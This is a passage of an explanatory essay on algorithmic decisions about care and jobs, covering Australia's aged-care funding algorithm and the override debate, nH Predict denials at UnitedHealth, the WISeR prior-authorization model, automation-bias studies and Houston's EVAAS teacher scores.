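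SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a family's complaint to the Commonwealth Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that a 91-year-old man in Melbourne died during the ten-month wait the algorithm had assigned him. These cases show how serious a wrong result can be, but not how often the algorithm is wrong, since people with satisfactory results have no reason to contact an advocacy group. They also do not show that a clinician would have given either person an earlier place.

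The outcomes of formal reviews are slightly better evidence. An applicant has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider, and about 800 people had done so by the time of the Hindustan Times article. The Aged Care Guide gives the results of 541 requests.

| Result of the request | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviewer upheld the decision | 92 |
| Reviewer varied the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
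| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on, or nearly three in five. That is not the error rate for the whole system, because people who ask for a review usually have a reason to think something went wrong. But the people who most need a review may be the least able to request one. Applicants often do not know how the algorithm reached its result, and somebody like Ruth would probably need a relative to write the letter for her.

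If the Rules bind reviewers as tightly as they bind assessors, a review can correct answers that were entered wrongly, but not a misjudgment the formula makes from correct answers. Under Robodebt, too, tribunals could cancel one person's debt while the government kept using the method that produced it.

### What the Ombudsman found

Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, published a 104-page report on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He agreed with the department that assessors currently have no legal authority to replace the algorithms' results, but he did not accept this as a defence because the department had helped to create the law. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes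 him as saying that the department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it created.

Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. Orange City Life reports that he called many of the outcomes inappropriate, but his investigation provides no basis for estimating how many were. His findings concern the law, the explanations given to the public and the department's supervision of the system. They show that nobody outside the department had good grounds to trust the results.

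He found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, one on opening automated decisions to scrutiny and review and the other on auditing them. He wrote that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box".

A departmental official had rejected the term "black box" a year earlier. In an email of 19 October 2025, apparently about the same Royal Commission recommendation, the official wrote that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official meant that the formula was explicit enough for an expert to follow, unlike the workings of many machine-learning systems, whereas Anderson meant that the public had no adequate explanation of how answers became results. Weizenbaum's exemption for programs built on explicit theory would not cover a formula that the government keeps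 partly secret. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026. Anderson welcomed this, but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

The department also supervised the assessors poorly. In December 2024 it awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for assessments, according to the national audit office's page *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. Yet the Ombudsman found that the department had not enforced the contracts' quality controls or checked that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. If an assessor is unqualified, the algorithm cannot give a sound result from the answers they enter, but they should not be overriding it either.

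### The government's defence

The government's first argument is that two people with the same needs should receive the same help, whichever assessor visits them. The department told assessors that the algorithm gives people with similar characteristics and needs the same level of funding. If assessors could change the level, an applicant might gain or lose A$20,000 a year depending on how strict the assessor was.

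The department also says that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method divides it fairly. The interests of people still waiting for care count here too. For example, a budget of A$3 million could support 100 people at an average of A$30,000 each. If assessors gave 20 of them an extra A$10,000 each, they would use A$200,000 that could have supported almost seven more people. Those people would stay in the queue, and no assessor would have to tell them why. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

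A related argument for the algorithm is that human judgement is fallible. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the tool as one of several Australian systems promoted as a more consistent, efficient and fair replacement for human judgement. Assessors do make mistakes, and the algorithm should be compared with them rather than with a clinician who never errs. But to show that the algorithm does better, the government would have to measure the errors of both in the same way.

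The department also denies that it has shut out clinical judgement. Assessors do use their judgement to conduct the interview, choose the clinical tests and answer the questions, and they later help draw up the person's support plan. But they apply that judgement to separate parts of the process. Ruth's assessor can record her mobility and memory accurately but has nowhere to enter the conclusion that level 3 will leave her unsafe.

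As evidence that the algorithm itself was sound, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments from 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it said had informed changes to the formula. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to UA.News, he believed that government statements had given the impression that this work concerned the current model, and that there had been no meaningful consultation on that model. The Aged Care Guide reports that it had already emerged at a Senate hearing that the algorithm had never been trialled before the rollout, and that the department had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override.

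Even a very large number of assessments would not show whether the funding levels are right. The Hindustan Times article describes a better method, in which researchers would assess many people, record the care they went on to need, and check whether those who received it did well. It says there is no public evidence that anyone has done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with a given set of answers would need. Their estimates may be reasonable, but a formula that reproduces them will also repeat any mistake the experts shared.

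The budget argument also has a weakness, at least for now. Rebekha Sharkie, a crossbench member of Parliament, said that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, blamed providers' limited capacity to deliver more services. If that is right, carers' time was scarcer than money, and higher funding for Ruth could still have taken hours of care from somebody else. But the department would then need to explain that it was rationing carers' time, and a low funding level would not accurately describe what Ruth needs. The Inspector-General suspects that several features of the programme, including the algorithm, serve to ration access. Even if the government has to ration care, it should tell Ruth if she needs level 5 but can only have level 3, so that she and her family can plan for the gap or argue for a larger budget.

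### A rule cannot foresee everyone

The case for restoring the override rests largely on individual justice, the idea that each person is owed a decision on the merits of their own case. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, discusses this idea in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*. The argument is that whoever writes a rule must choose in advance which facts will count, but people's lives contain relevant facts that nobody thought to include. An assessor who must follow the rule will therefore sometimes learn something important about a person and have to ignore it.

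Suppose a neighbour looks in on Ruth every evening to check the stove and lock the door. On the questionnaire, the assessor accurately records that Ruth's existing help meets her needs well. But the neighbour is moving away next month, and the form has no question about whether the help will last. The assessor knows that Ruth will soon be alone at night, but the algorithm sets her funding level as if the neighbour were staying.

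The department could add a question about future help, but the next applicant might have a son who will stay with her and whom she is afraid of. The argument depends only on the claim that nobody can write every such fact into a form beforehand, even if any one of them could be included. Bellenguez and colleagues say the same about analysts and exceptions.

Assessors overlook things too, and may have only one interview in which to notice them, but the argument requires only that they be able to act on what they do notice. A more serious difficulty is that many of the complaints about this algorithm have little to do with unforeseeable facts. Dementia is common in old age, and everyone who designed the tool knew that it mattered. If the formula gives dementia too little weight, it is a bad rule, and the remedy is a better one. The government has already made one such repair by creating an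 urgent pathway for older people with motor neurone disease, which helps them without requiring assessors to have discretion.

An override would still help people like Ruth while they wait for a better rule. The department could also learn from overrides where the rule is failing. If clinicians keep correcting a formula in the same direction for the same kind of patient, it probably needs a new weight. The department lost that information when it removed the override for funding levels, just as it put a new formula into use. But if better rules could fix most of the errors, individual justice supports human discretion only for the rest, and nobody has measured how many that would be.

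### Treating like cases alike

Consistency is also a form of justice, based on the old principle that like cases should be treated alike. The algorithm follows this principle in one sense, because the same answers always produce the same funding level. But it treats like people alike only if the answers capture what matters. Suppose Harold gives the same answers as Ruth, except that his neighbour is staying. They receive the same funding, although in a few weeks Ruth will need far more help than Harold. The principle also requires treating relevantly different cases differently, which the algorithm fails to do here.

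The algorithm also does not remove the differences between assessors. One may write that Ruth can shower by herself, and another that she can do so only if someone reminds her to turn off the hot water. The formula then gives her different levels. An assessor who believes the level will be wrong also has an incentive to slant the answers until the algorithm produces a better result. An open override would be better, because the software prompts the assessor for a reason that a supervisor can check later, whereas slanted answers come with no explanation.

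Still, discretion makes equal treatment harder. Articulate, persistent families are likely to get more from an assessor who can overrule the algorithm. Prejudice can also influence an assessor's decisions, and it is hard to detect when every case is supposedly unique. The department's insistence on uniformity would give a quiet applicant with no family some protection from these problems.

Written reasons can reduce the conflict between discretion and consistency. If Ruth's assessor raises her level because her evening help will end within a month, that reason also applies to the next applicant whose help is about to end. Supervisors can compare such decisions, and the department can turn frequent reasons into rules. As long as someone makes these comparisons, assessors can decide cases and still treat like cases alike. Decisions that an assessor cannot explain still conflict with consistency,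 which is a good reason not to allow them for a public benefit worth tens of thousands of dollars a year.

All this assumes that assessors would depart from the algorithm in the right cases, which researchers have studied in child protection. In aged care, the case for letting assessors override the algorithm is stronger than the case for giving them unlimited discretion. An assessor who has met Ruth should be able to change her level and record why, and somebody should check a sample of such changes for cost and fairness.

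### The override bill and the promised reviews

On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believe the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority. The Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored it. The governing Labor party opposed it and has a majority in the House of Representatives, which must also approve the bill. As Aged Care Insite describes the bill, assessors could correct only underestimates. That protects applicants, but it would leave any excessive funding in place while raising the total cost, so the government would have to find more money or accept longer queues.

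Under pressure from the vote, Rae promised his own mechanism (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). It would let organisations that employ assessors refer a case to the head of the department if the tool had not captured a person's needs. The Inspector-General thought this fell well short of an override. She asked the government to let clinical assessors overturn inappropriate results by the end of 2026, and pointed out that Australia trusts clinicians to decide who needs support in other programmes, such as those for chronic disease.

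Anderson also doubted that referral would be enough. He recommended changing the law to let assessment delegates, who formally approve funding, substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases.

The government now expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. This could satisfy the modest version of the argument against outsourcing, under which software is acceptable if a person can overrule it in time. Whether it does depends largely on what counts as exceptional. Ruth's dementia is an ordinary condition, so a route reserved for rare cases might exclude her even though her level is wrong. A reviewer in the department would also know her only from the file, unless the review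 gave great weight to the assessor's account of her.

In November 2026 the Senate committee that had received the Inspector-General's submission issued an interim report with 19 recommendations. The committee called for changing the law to allow a human override at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) specifies that clinicians would hold this power. The government has announced an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, with a report due in Parliament in the first half of 2027. If the reviewers have clinicians assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the algorithm's results, and then track what care the applicants turn out to need, Australia will have its first estimate of how often the algorithm and the clinicians are each wrong.

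## nH Predict: a predicted discharge date and the doctors who signed the denials

In Australia, assessors may not change the funding level set by the algorithm. At American insurers that use nH Predict, by contrast, a doctor must sign every refusal to pay for more care and is free to disagree with the software. Patients and former employees say the software's estimate still determined the outcome in many cases.

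### From past patients to a discharge date

nH Predict estimates how long someone will need to stay in a nursing home to recover from an operation, a fall or an illness. Its owner, naviHealth, manages this care for private insurers in Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the federal health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over, and Medicare Advantage is its privately run version, which more than half of those eligible now choose. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum for each member, so the insurer keeps more money when members use less care. An average nursing-home stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, while 30 days of care visits at home cost about $1,900, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). Private plans must still cover what traditional Medicare covers, which is typically up to 100 days in a nursing home after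 three days in hospital.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health-news outlet, investigated nH Predict in a 2023 series reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. A naviHealth case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software finds similar people in a database of six million past patients. Within minutes, it gives the expected hours of therapy, a length of stay and a target discharge date.

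Suppose five past patients resembled a new one, and they stayed 9, 12, 14, 20 and 30 days. Their average stay was 17 days, but two of them stayed longer. If their insurer had used that average as a deadline and stopped paying for everyone on day 17, those two would have lost 16 days of care between them, even though the average was correct.

Past length of stay is also a proxy for the care people needed. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that length of stay is not "some biological variable", because some people leave when they can no longer pay. The database includes other Medicare Advantage members, so if insurers cut some of their stays short, the software will have learned from those cuts. naviHealth has published no study of how accurate the predictions are.

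### Frances Walter's seventeenth day

Frances Walter was 85, lived alone in Wisconsin, and had a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. When she entered a nursing home in June 2019, nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage such stays.

Two days before the insurer refused further payment, a naviHealth medical director reviewed Walter's case and wrote that she had recovered enough to fall outside Medicare's criteria, citing the 16.6 days. The insurer stopped paying on day 17. Medical notes from that month recorded that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

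The estimate was poor evidence for the director's conclusion. It used facts available at the start to predict how long someone like Walter would usually take to recover. By day 15 the nursing home knew how she was actually doing, but the estimate included nothing from those two weeks. A director needed the notes to judge whether she could manage alone, and the estimate would have added little to them.

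Walter appealed. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Security Health Plan owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, to stay in care. She died in December 2022. The company declined to discuss her case, citing privacy law.

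The case is well documented and shows how an estimate could lead to a wrongful denial with a doctor involved. But it dates from a year before UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth, so it cannot show how UnitedHealth later used the tool.

### How a recommendation settles the case

Officially, nH Predict only informs decisions. A case manager runs it, follows the patient's progress, and either asks for more days or recommends a denial. A physician reviewer then makes the final decision. Former employees say several features of the work pushed each case towards the predicted date.

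- naviHealth told case managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on exactly that date.
- Managers questioned staff who asked for longer stays, and suggested retraining for those who did so repeatedly.
- One case manager had 27 patients, and 40 in a busy week, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly.
- A training document told staff how to answer a nurse who thought a patient unsafe to leave. They should cite similar patients across the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

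The training document shifted the burden of proof, much as Robodebt did. A nurse who had watched the patient for two weeks had to show why a statistic about other people did not apply. naviHealth said the document was meant to elicit evidence for a longer stay. The aim is reasonable, since nursing homes also profit from keeping patients, but the question still treats the estimate as correct until someone disproves it.

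The physicians were the last safeguard. In 2021 staff complained that one physician kept denying care for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which traditional Medicare covers. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If so, the review was nominal, and the case managers' objections never reached the person who could act on them. naviHealth said it did not know of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read every document. Nobody outside the company knows how often its physicians departed from the estimate. The accounts come from about eight current and former employees, most of them anonymous, although internal messages and documents support several of their claims.

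Patients who won an appeal sometimes gained only days. Gloria Bent told a Senate subcommittee that she overturned two denials for her husband Gary, who was recovering from brain surgery, but lost her appeal of a third a few days later. He came home feverish and went back to hospital the next day, where doctors treated him for bacterial meningitis. One former case manager said her supervisor had told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the review could start again. naviHealth said a new denial might follow because an obstacle to going home, such as the lack of a wheelchair ramp, had been resolved, or because it disagreed with the outside reviewer.

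### A target of 1%, measured across many patients

According to documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the days nH Predict projected. For 2023 it lowered the figure to less than 1%. naviHealth measured the target across all of a manager's patients, not for each stay. If nH Predict projected 100 days in total for ten patients, they could stay almost 101 days in total, and one of them could stay a week longer than projected if others left early.

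The target was still tight. A manager with 27 patients and an average estimate of 17 days could allow between four and five extra days in total, compared with nearly 14 under the 3% target. One patient who caught pneumonia could use up the whole allowance. The 2023 target also included patients who left early because they went home or back to hospital, while the 2022 document did not mention them. Including them may have made the new target easier to meet than it looks, but in a disturbing way, because a patient with a 17-day estimate who returned to hospital on day 3 would give the manager 14 spare days to use for others.

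A naviHealth spokesperson said the target used company-wide data, was one measure among several, and did not apply to the care of any individual. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork. Both accounts may be true, because a case manager can approve any particular extension under a target for the average, but one who is already over the target has a reason to refuse the next extension.

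### The insurer's position and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide that helps staff tell families and nursing homes what care a patient may need. It says medical directors make every decision to refuse coverage, using Medicare's criteria. The company denies that naviHealth uses the tool to refuse care or rewards staff for doing so.

Some evidence supports a milder view of the tool. Several former employees found it helpful for understanding patients and blamed how managers applied it. Most people would rather recover at home, where the risk of infection is lower. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations acknowledges studies in which Medicare Advantage members used less nursing-home and rehabilitation care than people in traditional Medicare and did as well or better, though most of these studies use data from 2018 or earlier. Shorter stays are therefore not harmful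 in themselves, but good average results would not have helped Walter.

Patients and their families are challenging UnitedHealth's account in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a federal lawsuit in Minnesota. They allege that the company used artificial intelligence "in place of real medical professionals" to deny care (complaint quoted in Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*). The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). He let the plaintiffs pursue their claim that UnitedHealth broke the terms of its own insurance plans.

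Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that plan documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke this promise by using nH Predict. Their claim does not depend on the tool's accuracy. If clinicians merely signed what the software produced, UnitedHealth may have broken its promise even to patients whose predicted dates were right. The claim could fail if clinicians did make the decisions, even if some of those decisions were bad. The court may have to settle what a doctor must do, beyond signing, to have made a decision.

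The court has not yet ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's care. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth, which had opposed the request, to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI in claims, as ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports. At a hearing on 1 September, the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). UnitedHealth wanted to add a filed-rate defence, which bars damages that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken objected in its *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that the deadline for doing so had passed more than a year earlier.

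### What the denial figures measure

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff examined a different stage of the process, prior authorization, in which an insurer must approve care before it begins. They obtained figures from UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm.

| Requests to UnitedHealthcare | Initially denied in 2019 | Initially denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
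| Nursing homes, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Nursing homes alone | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The nursing-home denial rate rose ninefold, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests. The timing suggests a connection, but UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide who could enter a nursing home. The figures also leave out people like Walter, whose insurers approved their admission and then stopped paying. The subcommittee described the data as troubling whether software or human discretion caused the denials.

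Overturn rates are even easier to misread, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations notes that patients appeal only a small share of denials and that insurers reverse most of those, but this doesn't mean that most denials are wrong. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 130 are wrong. Fifty patients appeal, 40 of them wrongly denied, and only those 40 win. The overturn rate is 80%, but the error rate is 13%. A low appeal rate doesn't show that the denials were right either, since 90 wrongly denied patients in this example never appealed.

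To find an error rate, someone has to check a sample of all denials. The inspector general of the federal health department did this for requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019, and found that 13% should have been approved under Medicare's rules. That figure covers many insurers and many kinds of care, so it is not an error rate for nH Predict, and nobody has published one.

Reviewers can also disagree about the same patient. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for the care of Dolores Millam, who had a broken leg, shortly after the discharge date the algorithm had predicted. An outside reviewer agreed that she no longer needed skilled care, but a judge later found that she was still "a safety risk" and ordered payment in full. Her family had meanwhile run up a bill of almost $40,000.

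### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks that demanding better oversight, an obvious remedy if doctors sign denials without changing them, usually fails. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for people to supervise algorithms and argues that people mostly cannot do this. It also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, because they offer a safeguard that does not work, while the frontline worker may take the blame for the results.

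Meeting minutes in the Senate report illustrate the second flaw, although they concern a private company and a different tool. In April 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee considered software that points reviewers to evidence in a patient's file. Members asked whether it might introduce bias, and were told that the doctor or nurse on the case was responsible for checking the evidence. The committee approved the tool after also hearing that it cut six to ten minutes from each review. Some of the time saved may have been spent searching for documents, but the committee treated the human check as a reason not to worry about bias just as reviewers were about to spend less time on each case.

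Experiments on automation bias test Green's first claim. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Half saw correct advice from a language model on all six cases, and half saw advice with deliberate errors in three. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%, although everyone was free to ignore the advice. Because the first group had correct advice rather than none, part of the gap may come from the second group losing useful help rather than deferring to errors.

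Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced, with the image in front of them, classified 82% correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong.

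*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary of algorithms, because a scandal over one used in childcare benefits was then in the news. But the result suggests that people defer to confident advice whatever its source, so a doctor might accept a colleague's wrong estimate as readily as the software's. The software's wrong estimates would still do more damage, because they affect far more patients.

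In Green's earlier experiments with Yiling Chen, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), online participants used a risk score to predict how defendants and borrowers would behave. They could not judge how accurate the score was, or how accurate they were themselves, and they did not rely on the score more when it was better. This is a further difficulty for human oversight, because an overseer has to judge accuracy to know when to override.

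These studies make the modest version of the argument against outsourcing harder to satisfy, because the radiologists had the time, information and authority it requires of a reviewer and still let many errors through. But the experiments do little to explain the complaints from inside naviHealth, where case managers did notice that patients were too ill to leave. Their problem was pressure from their superiors, which training to resist automation bias would not have relieved.

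Green's first claim is also too broad if it covers every kind of oversight. A judge corrected the error in Walter's case, with her medical notes at hand and no target to meet. The correction came more than a year late, but that was a fault of the appeal process, and a faster appeal could have kept her savings intact. Green would require organisations to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit the plan for public approval. An insurer could produce some of that evidence cheaply by slipping files with deliberately wrong discharge dates into its physicians' work and counting how many they catch.

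### WISeR: software review in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare now has a programme that relies on a similar promise of human review. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It is due to run through 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history.

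WISeR covers treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes and implants that stimulate nerves. CMS has a real problem to solve. Its *WISeR Model RFA*, which invited companies to apply, cites an estimate that waste accounts for a quarter of health spending. Some of that waste also harms patients, such as when they undergo surgery for an implant that doesn't help them.

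Six technology companies use AI to help review the requests. They can receive up to 20% of the savings from the care they deny, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. CMS adjusts their pay for speed and accuracy, but records that EFF obtained show that a low score reduces a company's pay by only 5–10%. If careless denials raised a company's savings by an eighth, it would still earn slightly more after a 10% cut.

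Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* reports that, as a safeguard, licensed clinicians are supposed to make every decision not to pay. EFF doubts that this is enough, and critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* say that busy clinicians tend to defer to the software. In early figures from Texas, the companies approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review, compared with 92% in Medicare Advantage nationally. The increase suggests that human review has had some effect. But AASM, a sleep-medicine association, took the Texas figures from EFF's lawsuit, which took them from the Washington Post. The figures also do not show whether reviewers corrected the software or doctors sent in missing paperwork, and patients had to wait in either case.

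*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays, denials and reports of harm in about 1,000 pages of records that EFF obtained by suing CMS. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. In the same period, CMS asked at least four of the six companies to explain or correct problems, including slow responses and technical failures. The records include complaints from doctors and clinics. Like the complaints about Australian aged care, these show what can go wrong but not how often.

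Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the programme's effects in October 2026. They compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Relative to other states, use of the steroid injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other reviewed services by 19.5%. Use of services that needed no approval did not change significantly, so WISeR probably caused the fall. Neprash said it was not yet clear whether patients had missed wasteful care or care they needed. CMS could start to find out by having independent doctors check a random sample of the denials, as the inspector general did for 2019.

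## Dismissal by score: Houston's teachers and Uber's drivers

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district in Texas rated many of its teachers partly by a statistical score that neither they nor the district could check. It told some of them that low scores were grounds for ending their contracts. Uber closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud, and it gave no details of the alleged fraud to three drivers who later sued. Judges in both cases had to consider what an organisation must tell people when it takes away their livelihood.

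### How pupils' test results became a teacher's score

A class's average test result is a poor measure of its teacher, because pupils who arrive far behind can learn a great deal and still come last. A value-added model therefore measures how much pupils' results improve. Houston licensed one called EVAAS from the software company SAS. Its exact calculations are secret, but a model of this kind works roughly as follows.

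1. It predicts each pupil's result from earlier tests, assuming that the pupil progresses as fast as the state average.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the pupil's actual result.
3. It averages these differences across the teacher's pupils.
4. It divides that average by its standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it.

Houston divided the resulting index into five bands, from "well above" (2 or more) to "well below" (less than −2), according to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas.

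Suppose Carmen teaches 25 ten-year-olds. Each pupil's result typically differs from the prediction by 10 points for reasons that have nothing to do with her, such as a bad night's sleep, a private tutor or lucky guesses. These differences partly cancel out across the class, so the class average has a standard error of 2 points (10 divided by the square root of 25). If her pupils score 4.2 points below their predictions on average, her index is −2.1, which puts her in the bottom band.

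That could happen even if Carmen is exactly as good as the average teacher. Among 1,000 teachers like her, chance alone would give about 159 an index below −1 in any one year, and about 23 of those would fall below −2. Weak teachers can also avoid the bottom band by chance. One who really lowers each pupil's score by 3 points a year would avoid it about seven years in ten.

Averaging three years of results would cut Carmen's standard error from 2 points to about 1.2, and the district kept a list of teachers with low three-year scores. But averaging does not remove a problem that recurs every year. A teacher who teaches the strongest pupils every year may show little growth because those pupils already score near the top of the test. Education Week (2017) mentions concerns about teachers of high-achieving pupils and of English learners in particular.

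The index is also easy to misread because it measures the strength of the evidence that a teacher differs from the average, not the size of the difference. If Carmen taught 100 pupils, the standard error would be 1 point, and a shortfall of 2.1 points would put her in the bottom band. With 25 pupils, the shortfall would have to be almost twice as large.

One of the teachers' own experts agreed that there was fairly good evidence of a link between a teacher's score and their effect on test results. A district could sensibly use such scores to compare two training programmes across hundreds of teachers, because most of the luck would cancel out, but it does not cancel out in one teacher's score for a single year.

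### How the district used the scores

In 2012 the district made low value-added results an official reason for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective based on their scores. Only 20–25% of those teachers left in each of the next few years, far short of the goal. But the district judged principals partly on progress towards it, so a principal who had watched Carmen teach well still had a reason to let her go. naviHealth's case managers faced similar pressure to match predicted discharge dates.

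Pupils' results made up half of a teacher's overall rating at first, and 30% from 2014–15. Most of the rest came from supervisors' assessments, which could have shown that a score was wrong. The teachers said the district made supervisors adjust their ratings to match the scores. The district denied this, and the court found enough evidence to leave the question for a trial. If the teachers were right, the assessments were no longer independent evidence about anyone's teaching.

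The district maintained that it had not dismissed anyone solely because of a low score. The union's president identified 12 members whose contracts he said the district had terminated for that reason. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to other posts before formal proceedings took place. The district confirmed that four of the 12 had received letters citing their value-added scores as grounds for termination. It also approved severance packages for dozens of teachers it had proposed to remove for poor performance and their pupils' lack of progress.

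Daniel Santos, one of the teachers who sued, had won awards for his teaching, but EVAAS rated him ineffective, according to the American Federation of Teachers, a national union. Someone should have looked into this conflict, even though the awards do not prove that the score was wrong.

### The ruling on secret scores

The Houston Federation of Teachers and nine teachers sued. In May 2017 Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, allowed one of their four claims to proceed. That claim relied on the constitutional right to due process, which requires a public school to explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. Based on the evidence so far, Smith found that Houston's teachers had no meaningful way to do this.

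SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, which did not audit the scores it received. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, and still could not reproduce the scores. If somebody found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. The district said that changing one teacher's information would mean paying to rerun the whole district's analysis, which might change everybody else's results. To be sure of her own score, Carmen would therefore have needed the data behind her colleagues' scores too.

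Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. They could question the laboratory's director, but the samples no longer existed. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the controllers could not test the samples for themselves. Houston's teachers similarly had a general description of the method but could not check their own results. Smith did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, but said that if secret scores are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop using them for such decisions.

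The teachers' other three claims failed. Smith held that the scores were rational enough for a government to use, because the constitution allows "blunt tools" that bring only marginal results. He also rejected the claims that the standard was too vague and that the district had denied teachers equal protection.

Even the claim that survived would have helped Carmen only to a limited extent. Smith used "accurate" to mean that SAS had calculated the score correctly from the right data. If an unlucky year had put Carmen at −2.1, checking the code and the data would only have confirmed the figure. The right to check a calculation protects people against typing errors and software faults, but a correct calculation doesn't show that the score measures good teaching.

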